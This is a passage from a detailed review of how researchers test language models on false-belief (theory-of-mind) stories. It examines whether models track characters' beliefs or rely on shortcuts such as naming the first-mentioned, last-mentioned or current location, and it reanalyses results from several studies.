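Both explanations fit the right-hand column less well. For Mark, the figure for the start location drops from 99% after "thinks" to 54% when the sentence is about where he will look. A fixed rule would give the same answer in both cases, so the verb must have some effect, as it does in the experiments on "thinks" by Trott and colleagues.

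The question about Mark is the most damaging of the four for claims of belief tracking, because Mark put the cat in the box himself and the answer requires no inference about glass or phone calls. This version is still flawed, because it extends the closing remark about not knowing what happened in the room to both men, which might suggest that something happened after Mark left. A careful reader would still choose the box, since the story describes no later move.

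Ullman made similar changes to another classic task, in which a container is mislabeled. In Kosinski's version, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label. She should believe that the bag contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 predicted this. But it still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

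Recency may have contributed to two of these errors. The stories about the friend and about Sam's own label both end by repeating that the label says chocolate. Ullman also noticed that in several other variations, a label read late in the story strongly affected the answer. Recency can't explain the other two errors, because the last food word in the stories about the transparent bag and about Sam's inability to read is "popcorn".

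Small differences in the prompt also changed the model's completions. With the transparent bag, "popcorn" had a probability of 0% after "She believes that the bag is full of" but 58% after a sentence saying that Sam was delighted and loved eating it. Ullman had originally reported an error on the second wording too, but later traced it to an accidental double space in the story, which made "chocolate" the more probable completion. Neither the always-start rule nor recall of a plot predicts that an extra space would matter, and a single prompt is weak evidence for either.

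### When the change makes the story harder

Part of the dispute is how much weight a few failures deserve. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a reply from the creator of the original tasks that Ullman had selected only two of the forty. Ullman argues that failures should count for more than averages. A machine that answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 and then fails completely on 213 × 261 hasn't learned to multiply, even though it scores above 99%. That argument works if the altered story, like the longer multiplication, requires only the ability in question, but it is weaker if the alteration also requires something else.

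In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) built a larger set of examples. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around him. They wrote up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's false-belief stories, following Ullman's changes, and added true-belief versions of the label stories, in which the label is correct. The set has 183 questions on 40 stories, with 110 about labelled containers and 73 about objects that move.

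GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right on 18.8% of the label stories with a transparent container. Random choice between the two foods would give 50%, so the models systematically preferred the answer to the unaltered story. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow heuristics. They also show that the original stories are very similar. For example, one about a bottle of beer labelled "wine" and another about a hard drive of audio files labelled "video files" match almost phrase for phrase. This similarity makes it more plausible that the models are recalling a pattern, and it means that twenty such stories provide less evidence than twenty independent ones.

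In the same study, GPT-4 scored 70% on a sample of 400 multiple-choice ToMi questions, and 73% when it wrote out its reasoning first. ToMi includes questions about the object's original and present locations as well as about beliefs, so these averages are weak evidence about any rule the model might use to choose a location.

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, asked why the transparent container was so hard for models. To answer correctly, a model has to infer that Sam sees through the container, looks at it when she reads the label, and recognises what is inside. The researchers made each of these steps explicit in turn, using 14 label stories and collecting 20 answers to each version.

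GPT-4 was right 20% of the time on the unmodified stories, and explaining that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Adding that the character looks at the container raised accuracy to 40%. When the text also said that she "recognizes what is inside", accuracy reached 90%. GPT-3.5 improved too, but only to 54%.

The added sentence increases the distance between the label and the answer, so the gain could be a recency effect. Pi and colleagues tested this with a sentence of almost the same length in which the character recognises what the label says. GPT-4's accuracy was 27%, so distance accounts for at most about 7 points of the 70-point gain. In another control, the character "visualizes" what is inside, and accuracy was 56%, so a reference to her mind helped even when the text didn't say that she knew the contents.

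One added sentence completely changed GPT-4's answer, though the rest of the story was the same. Pi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was not simply completing a familiar pattern. But they also think that someone with a robust theory of mind would infer that the character recognizes the contents without being told, so the result only partly defends the model. A sceptic could add that "recognizes what is inside" comes close to giving the answer. Pi and colleagues also point to a study in which people did relatively poorly on the transparent label stories, which makes a model's failure on them weaker evidence that it lacks a theory of mind.

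These experiments support Hu and colleagues' warning that alterations can test several abilities at once, but they apply directly only to the label stories. Nobody in this exchange made the same step-by-step changes to the cat story, and the question about Mark has no missing inference to spell out.

### Requiring a correct answer to every version

Kosinski's first set contained only false-belief scenarios. After reviewers and other researchers criticised it, he added three true-belief controls to each task and then reversed all four scenarios. In the controls for the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag, the bag has a correct label, or a cousin phones to tell her what it contains. In the reversed versions, "popcorn" and "chocolate" change places. Each of the eight scenarios has one question about the facts and one about the protagonist's belief, and a model gets credit for the task only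 if it answers all sixteen correctly.

Swapping "chocolate" and "popcorn" throughout the story exposes a model that prefers chocolate to popcorn in any bag. It doesn't expose a rule based on position, because each word takes the other's place in the text. A model that answers with the word after "the label on the bag says" is right in both versions. The controls expose this rule, because when Sam has looked inside the bag, the label still says "chocolate" but the right answer is "popcorn". The first- and last-mention rules already fail on the original false-belief story, where "popcorn" is both the first and the last food mentioned but Sam should believe the bag contains chocolate.

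A rule that ignores the protagonist's knowledge averages 50% on pairs of true- and false-belief stories, but it scores zero here because it always gets one of the pair wrong and a task counts as solved only if every answer is correct. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), the published version of Kosinski's paper, reports that GPT-3-davinci-003 (the version of GPT-3.5 that Ullman had tested) and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo each solved 20% of the forty tasks. ChatGPT-4 solved 75%, which the paper compares to the performance of six-year-olds in past studies, although those children took different tasks because Kosinski's were newly written. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so the scores don't show what current systems can do.

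A strict criterion also makes it hard to tell an unreliable model from one that uses a shortcut. If a model answered each question correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would solve 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, of the tasks, close to the 20% that the two older models solved. A model that tracked beliefs perfectly in one fifth of the tasks and always gave the start location in the rest would also score 20%. Researchers need the accuracy for each scenario to distinguish these two kinds of model.

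### Screening later test sets for shortcuts

Later developers screened their benchmarks for shortcuts before release. For OpenToM, a set of stories about characters' beliefs and feelings, this screening included revising 17.8% of the narrative drafts. Revision can remove a phrase that gives away the answer, if someone notices it. An order of locations that is natural in every individual story is easy to miss, because the problem shows only when someone compares the order with the right answers across the whole set.

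ToMATO (2025) tested whether particular words were correlated with the correct answers. Applied to the stories about Mira, the same test would catch a set in which "watches" always went with the end location, but it would not catch a rule about position. Suppose a set contains the classic false-belief story about the drawer and the jar, along with a copy in which those two words are swapped. Both stories contain the same words, and "drawer" is right in one and "jar" in the other, so no word predicts the answer, but the first-mention rule still gets both right.

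## Experiments that balance the order in which locations are mentioned

The 192 passages that Trott and colleagues wrote for GPT-3 vary the order of the locations independently of the protagonist's knowledge. Researchers have since given them to dozens of newer models. There are 12 scenarios with 16 versions each, so every combination of knowledge (false or true belief) and final sentence ("thinks" or "goes to get") has 48 passages. The start location is mentioned last in 24 of these and the end location in the other 24, and the first mentions are split in the same way. Readers can use these counts to check a published accuracy against the recency and first-mention rules, even when an article does not report results by order.

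### GPT-3 leaned towards the first location

Trott and colleagues tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. It gave the correct location the higher probability in 143 of 192 passages (74.5%). No shortcut that averages 50% on a crossed set can account for that score by itself.

The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how much each of four features of a passage shifts the log-odds when the others stay the same: the protagonist's knowledge, the final sentence, the first-mentioned location and the last-mentioned location. The log-odds of the start location fell when the protagonist had seen the move, as they should. The last-mentioned location had no significant effect, but the first-mentioned location did. Mentioning the start location first raised its log-odds by 1.32, which multiplies its odds by about 3.7. If GPT-3 gave the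 two locations equal probability when the end location came first, mentioning the start location first instead would raise the start location's probability from 50% to 79%.

This preference helps on false-belief stories and hurts on true-belief stories when the start location comes first, as it does in the classic order. Suppose that Mira's informational access puts a model's log-odds at +0.5 after the false-belief story and −0.5 after the true-belief story, averaged over both orders. An effect of 1.32 adds 0.66 when the drawer comes first and subtracts 0.66 when the jar does:

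| Story | Correct answer | Drawer mentioned first | Jar mentioned first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False belief | drawer | +1.16 | −0.16 |
| True belief | jar | +0.16 | −1.16 |

When the passage mentions the drawer first, the model answers "drawer" both times and passes the classic test. When the jar comes first, it answers "jar" both times. It scores 50% overall, although what Mira saw shifts its log-odds by a full unit. If what she saw moved the log-odds to +1 and −1 instead, all four answers would be right, and the order would affect only how strongly the model preferred them. GPT-3 was between these cases and answered about three quarters of the passages correctly. A researcher who had given it only classic false-belief stories would have overestimated how much it relied on the protagonist's knowledge.

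The estimate of 1.32 has a standard error of 0.274, so the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.2 to 6.4. The article gives no coefficient for the last-mentioned location. But the design treats first and last mentions alike, so that coefficient's standard error should be about the same, and an effect smaller than roughly 0.54 in either direction (a factor of 1.7 in the odds) would not have reached significance. GPT-3 may therefore have had a mild recency preference, or a mild preference against the last-mentioned location, that this experiment was too small to detect.

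### People on the same passages

Trott and colleagues also recruited 1,156 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read one passage and then, on a new page, completed its last sentence with a single word. Participants also answered two questions about where the object was at the start and at the end.

The researchers excluded 513 people who got at least one of these questions wrong, 13 who were not native English speakers and 17 whose completion named neither location. The remaining 613 were right 82.7% of the time. This figure averages over false and true beliefs, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues quote it as people's accuracy on false beliefs alone.

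Without the exclusions, human accuracy was 55.8%. Among all answers that named the start or end location, it was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's 74.5%. Whether people outperformed GPT-3 therefore depends on which participants are included. Trott and colleagues preregistered their exclusion rules, and three quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither location, which suggests inattention rather than confusion between the two. The retained participants are probably the better guide to how attentive readers answer.

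Still, the researchers treated GPT-3 and the human participants differently in this comparison. GPT-3 answered both check questions correctly on 86% of the passages, but the researchers also counted its answers on the rest. On the passages where it passed the checks, its accuracy could have been between about 70% and 87%, depending on how often it got a check question and the false-belief question wrong on the same passage. The top of that range is above the human participants' accuracy.

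Jones, Trott and Bergen reused these passages and human answers in a set of six tests in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (2024). They acknowledge that excluding people who fail attention checks may inflate the human score. They also mention that people were at a disadvantage because they could not look back at the passage while answering, whereas the model had the whole text available.

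In a separate regression analysis, Jones and colleagues tested whether GPT-3's log-odds captured everything that made people choose one location over the other. If they did, adding the protagonist's knowledge to a regression that already included the log-odds would not improve its predictions of human answers. Adding it improved the predictions almost as much as it did without the log-odds, with the statistic that measures the improvement falling only from 31.7 to 30.4. People evidently used the protagonist's knowledge in a way that GPT-3's probabilities hardly reflect.

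That regression also included order of mention, but the main text doesn't report whether order affected people. It is therefore unclear whether human readers share GPT-3's preference for the first location.

Another of the six tests depends on what a character knows. A speaker remarks that it is cold in a room where the heater is broken, and the reader has to say whether this is a request to turn on the heater. The remark makes little sense as a request if the speaker knows the heater is broken. GPT-3 called every such remark a request, so its accuracy was 50%, and the speaker's knowledge had no significant effect on its probabilities. The test is hard for people too, who averaged only about 62%. Still, GPT-3's result gives some reason to doubt that its sensitivity to who saw an object move came from a general ability to track what characters know.

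### Forty-one open models

GPT-3 is only one model, and OpenAI has since withdrawn it. In the 2026 study, Trott and colleagues gave the passages to 41 downloadable models from five families. They ran the same regression on each and corrected for the number of tests. The protagonist's knowledge had a significant effect in 14 of the models, always in the right direction.

The 41 language models had an average accuracy of 56.4%. The best, all versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3. In the simple model of mixed strategies, the weight on belief is 0.49 for the best language models, 0.13 for the average one and 0.65 for the 613 people. This weight covers any strategy that gives the right answer in every order.

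Larger models did better, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. One exception was OLMo 2, whose 13-billion-parameter version did better than the 32-billion-parameter one. In the GPT-3 series, Jones and colleagues report about 60% for the largest model before any instruction training, compared with 51%, 46% and 48% for the three smaller models.

Trott and colleagues used an online service to test seven more models, with up to 72 billion parameters. The protagonist's knowledge had a significant effect in all seven, but accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%. A version of Mixtral scored lowest; its log-odds shifted in the right direction, but the shift did not change many of its answers.

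The prompt format made little difference. The 21 instruction-trained models averaged 59.4% when they completed a sentence and 62% when they answered a question such as "Where does David think the wine is?" The best models did no better with the question. Neither format let the models write out their reasoning, and the sample leaves out the most capable commercial systems, so the scores are weak evidence of how current assistants perform.

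The regressions for the 41 models include both the first-mentioned and the last-mentioned location, but the preprint and its appendices report neither coefficient. It is therefore unknown whether the newer models share GPT-3's preference for the first location. Average accuracy doesn't settle this, because a model that averages 74.5% could be right in every passage where the last-mentioned location is correct and in only 49% of the others, an order gap of 51 points. At an average of 56.4%, the gap could be as large as 87 points.

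### "Thinks" and "goes to get"

The wording of the final sentence had a larger effect on GPT-3 than the order of the locations. The odds of the start location were about 19 times as high after "Sean thinks the book is in the" as after "Sean goes to get the book from the". Whatever Sean had seen, GPT-3 favoured the start location after "thinks" and the end location after "goes to get". What he had seen still affected how strongly it favoured them, especially after "goes to get".

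The 2026 study by Trott and colleagues found that the odds of people giving the start location as their answer were 2.8 times as high after "thinks". The strength of this bias varied greatly among the models, and the human bias was almost exactly in the middle of their range. By contrast, what the protagonist had seen affected people more than it affected any of the 41 models.

The researchers suggest that the bias is easier to learn because it depends only on the word, whereas working out what Sean believes requires keeping track of who was in the room when the book moved.

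Kouwenhoven and colleagues looked at the bias in 17 models from six families. They fitted one regression to all the answers, predicting whether each was correct, and found a crossover. "Goes to get" lowered accuracy on false beliefs and raised it on true ones, while "thinks" did the opposite. Their most detailed figures are for OLMo 2 at the end of the main stage of its training, before any instruction training:

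| Accuracy | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False belief, "goes to get" | 0.250 | 0.042 | 0.542 | 0.833 |
| False belief, "thinks" | 0.292 | 0.562 | 0.938 | 0.979 |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 0.771 | 1.00 | 0.896 | 0.750 |
| True belief, "thinks" | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.188 | 0.354 |

The article introduces these figures with a statement that the explicit wording hurts performance on false beliefs, but the figures and the rest of the article show the opposite.

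After "goes to get", the 7-billion-parameter model named the end location in all 48 true-belief passages and in 46 of the 48 false-belief passages. It was defaulting to the object's actual location, not following a last-mention rule. The start location comes last in half of the passages, so a last-mention rule would have been right on 24 of the false-belief passages, as would a first-mention rule. The model was right on two.

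The 13-billion-parameter model has the opposite problem after "thinks". It scored 0.938 on false beliefs but only 0.188 on true beliefs (9 of 48 passages). It named the start location in 94% of the false-belief passages and 81% of the true-belief ones, so what the protagonist saw shifted its answers by only 13 percentage points. After "goes to get", the figures were 54% and 10%, a difference of 44 points. The model therefore scored better on false beliefs after "thinks", even though its answers there depended less on what the protagonist knew.

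The same figures can be used to count how many of each model's 192 answers agree with a given rule:

| Share of answers that agree with | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The protagonist's belief | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |
| The reality default | 74% | 77% | 40% | 32% |
| The always-start rule | 26% | 23% | 60% | 68% |
| Start after "thinks", otherwise end | 52% | 71% | 78% | 64% |

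The reality default describes the two smaller models best. The rule based on "thinks" describes the 13-billion-parameter model better than the protagonist's belief, although the belief matches 64% of its answers. The belief fits best only for the largest model, where the always-start rule comes within five points. The rules overlap, so the shares don't add up to 100%, and a random guess would match any of them half the time. The article combines the orders, so its figures don't show the shares for the first- and last-mention rules.

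The averages in the top row also differ from the 41-model study on which OLMo 2 model is better. In the top row, the 32-billion-parameter version is ahead, at 73% against 64%, whereas Trott and colleagues found the 13-billion-parameter version ahead, with 74.5%. Trott and colleagues tested the finished models and used the raw probabilities of the location words, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues took their OLMo 2 figures from an earlier point in training and applied their whole-word correction. Neither group reports which of these differences explains the disagreement.

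Verbatim recall of the passages is unlikely to explain these results. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the later training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 for the text of the passages and found no matches. For the web pages used in earlier training, they checked known links to the dataset and found only pages that did not contain the stories. The models could still have learned the general plot from other Sally–Anne stories.

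The crossover changed with the type of post-training. Across the 17 models, instruction training recovered part of the accuracy lost on false beliefs after "goes to get". Training for step-by-step reasoning increased that loss and also lowered accuracy on true beliefs. However, the reasoning models were tested without writing out any reasoning, so the result shows only how this training changed their immediate preference.

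### What balanced orders rule out

Kouwenhoven and colleagues say that the drop in accuracy can't be due to a bias towards the first or last location, because their passages balance the order of mention. The counts support this claim for the most striking drop. The 13-billion-parameter model named the start location in 39 of the 48 true-belief passages that end with "thinks". The start location comes last in only 24 of these, so at least 15 of the wrong answers named a location that wasn't mentioned last. The same reasoning applies to the first-mentioned location. Neither bias could lower accuracy to 0.188 in a balanced set, so some preference for the start location itself must be involved.

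But balancing the order doesn't show that order had no influence. All nine correct answers could have come from the 24 passages that mention the end location last, for an accuracy of 38% in that order and zero in the other. Order could have an even larger effect when the score is near 50%. After "goes to get", the same model was right on 26 of 48 false-belief passages. It might have been right on about half of the passages in each order, or on all 24 that mention the start location last and only two that mention the end location last. In the second case, the model would almost always have chosen the location mentioned last.

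The regression behind the crossover can't distinguish these possibilities because it has no term for order. Its predictors are the model's size and type of training, the protagonist's knowledge and the final sentence. A simple term for the first-mentioned location would not be enough, because the regression predicts whether an answer is correct. When the start location comes first, a preference for the first location makes false-belief answers more accurate and true-belief answers less accurate, and the two effects could cancel. The regression would need to let the effect of order differ between false and true beliefs. Trott and colleagues avoid this problem by predicting the log-odds of the start location, because a preference for the first location shifts them in the same direction in both kinds of story.

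The missing term matters most for the reasoning models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that reasoning training might strengthen simple habits such as picking the last location mentioned. They find that these models do worse in some conditions, but they can't tell whether that habit is responsible because they don't separate the orders.

Their regression also has no term for the 12 scenarios, so it treats a model's answers to 16 versions of the same story as independent. This probably makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The crossover is large enough that it is unlikely to disappear with a better regression, and it also appears in GPT-3 and in the separate analysis of the 41 models. The smaller differences between types of training are less certain.

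### How the pattern develops during training

Rivière and colleagues used publicly released checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia, copies of the models saved at different points in training, to trace when the models begin to do better than chance on the 192 passages. The Pythia models had trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the OLMo 2 models on 4 to 5 trillion.

Neither model size nor the amount of training text was enough on its own to improve performance. The Pythia models stayed around chance at every size up to 12 billion parameters, and so did the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, although it was trained on more than ten times as much text. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, towards the end of the main training stage.

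Kouwenhoven and colleagues also describe the ability as late, but in comparison with grammar. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored above 80% on a test of English grammar within the first 25 billion tokens, but it needed at least 300 billion, still less than a tenth of its training, to stay above chance on the false-belief passages. Its scores then fluctuated, and its accuracy on the stories with false beliefs fell. It did not keep its earlier gains, and by the end of the main training stage it was right on only 29 of the 96 false-belief passages.

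Near the end of the 13-billion-parameter model's main stage, its accuracy abruptly dropped on true beliefs with "thinks" and rose on false beliefs with "goes to get". Both changes were shifts towards the start location, though Rivière and colleagues present them as a loss and a gain. The gain on false beliefs is therefore weaker evidence of a new understanding than it appears, since a growing preference for the start location would also produce it. That preference can't be the whole explanation, because it would also have made the model fail on true beliefs with "goes to get". The model still got 43 of those 48 passages right at the end of the stage, according to figures from Kouwenhoven and colleagues.

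Later training raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on false beliefs with "goes to get", but hardly changed its scores with "thinks". Kouwenhoven and colleagues find similar gains on false beliefs in several sizes of OLMo 2, especially the smaller ones. Later training mostly made no difference on true beliefs, but it considerably lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy.

### Questions about the character who moved the object

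Rivière and colleagues also asked about the character who moved the object, such as Marta, who moves David's wine from the garage to the fridge. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the odds of the start location were about 2.5 times as high when the protagonist had missed the move as when the protagonist had not. The verb had a stronger effect. The odds were about nine times as high after "Marta thinks" as after the sentence about fetching the wine. After "thinks", the model on average assigned a higher probability to the garage than to the fridge, although Marta had put the wine in the fridge herself. The only other model in the study to make this error was the smallest Pythia, with 14 million parameters. GPT-3.5 had made the same kind of error about Mark in Ullman's cat story.

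These results make the same model's 74.5% on the original questions harder to interpret. When David misses the move, the model's answers about him correctly shift towards the garage, but its answers about Marta shift the same way, so part of the effect is not specific to David. The model may associate phrases like "while David is gone" with the start location, or it may track that someone has a false belief without connecting it to the right person.

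Subtracting the shift in the log-odds for Marta from the shift for David could isolate the part that is specific to David. If nothing remained, the model's success on the original questions would depend on features of the story unrelated to whose belief is in question. The article reports both sets of answers but does not make this comparison.

The researchers then asked the model factual questions about the events. It learned to identify where the object was at the start and at the end before it did well on the belief questions, and it was more accurate on the factual questions throughout. One would expect this order if beliefs about a situation depend on knowing the situation. The model could also correctly identify who had moved the object.

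But when the sentence was "The person who put the wine in the garage was", the model tended to name Marta. It made this error throughout training, and rewording the questions to differ only in the location did not remove it. The model was better at predicting where David would look for the wine than at identifying him as the person who had put it there.

Neither the first-mention rule nor the last-mention rule, applied to names, explains this mistake. In the passages the articles reprint, the protagonist is both the first character mentioned and the last one mentioned before the question, so either rule would have given the right name.

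## Experiments that vary what was seen, how long ago, and in what order

Steele and colleagues report the order gap, which most of the studies with balanced passages do not. Their test uses colours instead of locations. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben then paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them painting. The model completes a sentence about what colour Carol thinks the cup is. The researchers randomise whether she sees the first painter or the second, so the last colour in the story is the right answer about half the time.

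### Two painters and one observer

| Model | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | Accuracy about half as high when Carol sees the first painter |
| Falcon3, 3 billion | Unreliable, with no strong lean towards the last colour |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Accuracy 0.87, order gap 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo, 7 billion each | Right in both orders |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 | No errors |

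The open models each answered 200 items and the two commercial ones 60.

For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the simple mixture model gives a weight of 2 × 0.87 − 1 = 0.74 on what Carol saw and 0.28 on the last colour. These add up to 1.02, but shares of the same answers can't total more than 1. Rounding explains only part of the excess, because with equal numbers of items in each order, an accuracy that rounds to 0.87 allows a gap of at most 0.27 between the two orders. An uneven split could explain the rest, since random assignment rarely divides 200 items exactly in half. For example, if Carol saw the last painter in 107 items, and the model got all of those and 67 of the other 93 right, its accuracy would be 0.87 and the gap 0.28.

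In that example, the model is right 72% of the time when the last colour is the wrong answer, so what Carol saw decides most of its answers even then.

Steele and colleagues say the small Pythia model relies purely on recency, which seems too strong. If it did, its accuracy would drop from 100% in one order to zero in the other, not just halve. Under the mixture model, a fall from 67% to 33% would mean that Pythia ignored what Carol saw, repeated the last colour in a third of the items and guessed in the rest.

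The order gap of 0.28 in this test could come from either the last-mention rule or the reality default. Ben's red paint covers Anna's blue, so the last colour mentioned is also the cup's current colour, and both shortcuts give the same answer to every item. That answer is right when Carol sees only Ben, because her belief is true, and wrong when she sees only Anna, because her belief is false. As in Mira's story, a change of wording would separate the two shortcuts. In "Before Ben paints the cup red, Anna paints it blue", the last colour mentioned is blue, but the cup ends up red.

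Another test in the same article does separate them by stating both the belief and the fact. One sentence gives the colour Anna believes the cup is, another gives its real colour, and their order is random. Base models (those without instruction training) often failed questions about the real colour because they tended to repeat whichever colour came last. The reality default can't explain those errors, since it would have given the right answer.

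Four worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this in the larger models. The examples were worded differently from the test items, so a model could not succeed by copying their form. Across all the models Steele and colleagues tested this way, accuracy on the belief question ranged from 82% to 100%, and at most 3% of the answers named the real colour instead. This test is easier than the one with the painters in one respect, because the text states Anna's belief, so the model doesn't have to infer it from what she saw.

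Worked examples had mixed effects at 3 billion parameters. On the task that states the belief and the fact, they led the model to adopt a strategy that depended on order, and its answers about belief got worse. On the painters task, accuracy with four examples was 0.87 in both orders. Qwen2.5 had the same mean accuracy without examples, so the mixture model still assigns 0.74 to what Carol saw, but the recency effect is gone. Part of the difference between the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models therefore comes from prompting.

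### Swapping whom the observer saw

Steele and colleagues also took items with two painters and changed only whom Carol saw. The positions of the colours and the final colour of the cup stayed the same, so the last-mention rule, the first-mention rule and the reality default would each give the same answer before and after the swap. Across 200 items per model, the answer changed to the other painter's colour 99% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 98.5% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 99.5% for Mistral.

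A model evidently has to read the sentence about Carol to give these answers, but it could do so without connecting sight to belief. In the printed example, the name of the painter Carol saw comes right after "sees". A model could take that name, find the sentence in which that person paints, and copy the colour. Grant and colleagues suspected a similar shortcut in their memory networks.

As a control, the researchers added a clause about who saw what to items that state the belief outright. The answer stayed the same in 100% of cases for both sizes of Qwen2.5 and 95% for Mistral, so mentioning who saw what does not always change these models' answers. The basic form of these items contains only one colour to repeat, so the control would be more demanding if the added clause always introduced a second.

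A further experiment tested gpt-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, on stories in which a later event conflicts with a stated belief. Each condition had 80 items. The table shows the answer each rule would produce if the story first states that Carol believes the cup is blue.

| What happens next | Last colour | Present colour | Carol's belief | Most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
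| She sees Ben paint it red | red | red | red | red (91.2%) |
| Ben paints it red out of her sight | red | red | blue | blue (83.8%) |
| She sees Ben paint it red, and the story then repeats that she believes it is blue | blue | red | blue | blue (100%) |

The middle row is the strongest evidence against a pure last-mention rule. Both that rule and the reality default predict "red" every time, but 67 of the 80 answers were "blue". Either could explain the other 13. The perfect score in the last row excludes a rule that seeing always overrides a stated belief, but it isn't evidence against recency, because the last-mention rule also predicts "blue" there.

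The rule "take the last colour in a sentence about something Carol saw or believes" fits all three rows. The memory networks with a separate memory for each character could succeed with the same rule, but gpt-4o-mini had to select the relevant sentences itself. Steele and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on an open model, and they treat it as evidence only about behaviour.

### The same check with two locations

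A model that handles both orders in one kind of story may rely on position in another. Steele and colleagues found an example when they returned to the classic plot and asked a second-order question. One character puts an object somewhere and leaves, another moves it, and the model has to say what the second character thinks the first believes. The text mentions the two locations in random order.

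The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had scored 0.88 on the second-order test with colours (Anna knows the cup is red, and the question is what she thinks Ben thinks). On locations it scored between 0.57 and 0.65 in two runs, with an order gap of 0.6 to 0.7. It was right in the great majority of stories told in one order and wrong in most of those told in the other. The mixture model gives position a weight of 0.6 to 0.7 and belief only 0.14 to 0.30.

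The instruction-trained Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with a gap of 0.07. GPT-4o and two open models with 70 and 72 billion parameters made no errors, while instruction-trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters stayed near chance.

These high scores exclude the first- and last-mention rules but not the always-start rule, because in every story the first character misses the move and the second character knows the first missed it. The painter test avoids this weakness because Carol sees the first coat in some items and the second coat in others.

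### StorySim and the distance to the unseen move

Randomising the order of two events doesn't control how far apart they are. In the classic story, only a sentence or two separates the object's two locations. If recency matters, its effect might depend on how much text lies between the move and the question, and testing this requires longer stories. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) introduces StorySim, a program that generates such stories.

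The user gives StorySim a "storyboard", which lists the characters, a map of the locations, the length of the story and a few events that have to happen at fixed times. The program fills in the rest at random, subject to the map, and writes each event as a short sentence in which someone enters a room. In the main experiment there are eight characters, six locations with three exits each, and 100 events. The storyboard looks like this if the protagonist is Bob and the person he has a belief about is Anne:

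| Event | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 to 9 | Characters move at random |
| 10 | Bob and Anne are together in one room |
| 11 | Anne goes to a second room, and Bob sees where she goes |
| The next *d* events | Only other characters move |
| 12 + *d* | Anne goes to a third room, and Bob doesn't see it |
| The rest, up to 100 | Only other characters move |

The model is asked where Bob thinks Anne is, and the correct answer is the second room. Getachew and Saparov call *d* the mislead distance, the number of steps between Bob's last information about Anne and the move that makes his belief false. It ranges from 5 to 80 in the experiments.

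Wrong answers are more informative with three rooms than with two locations. Someone who answers with the third room is reporting where Anne is, and someone who answers with the first is using information that Bob knows is out of date. The last location word in the text usually comes from a sentence about another character, so the literal last-mention rule would name a room more or less at random. The recency rule Getachew and Saparov have in mind is to name the last room that *Anne* entered. She is still there at the end, so in these stories their rule gives the same answer as the reality default.

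The first test compared GPT-4 with DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on very short stories. Both answered every Sally–Anne story correctly. On random stories that also had five events, GPT-4 was right 75% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 87%. On longer StorySim stories, twelve students who had not seen the task before averaged 96%.

This comparison is relevant to why GPT-3.5 kept giving the start location in Ullman's altered cat story. Both models did better on the familiar plot, as expected if they recalled how it ends. A general habit of naming the first place would have made them fail the random stories, where Bob sees Anne leave the first room. But the random stories also differ from Sally–Anne in having an extra location and in moving a person instead of an object, and some of the drop may come from those differences.

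### What happened as the distance grew

In the first version of their article, from June 2025, Getachew and Saparov predicted that a longer mislead distance would raise accuracy because of recency bias. DeepSeek-R1 became more accurate on the first-order question, and they took this as a sign of this bias. GPT-4 was less accurate and showed no clear trend.

The storyboard implies the opposite prediction, that a model biased toward Anne's most recent location should do worse as the distance grows. Every story has 100 events, and Bob always gets his last information about Anne at event 11. Only the unseen move shifts, from event 17 when the distance is 5 to event 92 when it is 80, so a longer distance puts the wrong answer closer to the question without moving the right one.

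DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, improved largely because it ran out of space less often at longer distances. Running out of space before giving an answer was its most common failure. In one response that the researchers reprint, it lists the events one by one, wrongly identifies contradictions in the story, and goes back over the list until the text breaks off.

A change of this kind can raise accuracy even if the finished answers are no better. Suppose a model runs out of space in 30 of 100 stories at a short distance and gets 60 of the other 70 right. At a long distance, it runs out in only 10 and gets 77 of the other 90 right. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 77%, but the share of finished answers that are correct stays at about 86%. Measuring the effect of recency would require comparing only the finished answers.

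Getachew and Saparov suggest that DeepSeek-R1 has trouble when the relevant event is less recent. But the event that determines Bob's belief is equally far from the question at every distance tested, so its recency doesn't explain why the failures became rarer.

In a 2026 revision of the article, Getachew and Saparov drop the recency explanation and report "no significant evidence of recency bias". The revision adds more models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and two versions of Llama 4. Of the models tested, o3-mini did best on the first-order question and worst on the second-order one. Neither version of the experiment gives good grounds for attributing the models' errors to recency.

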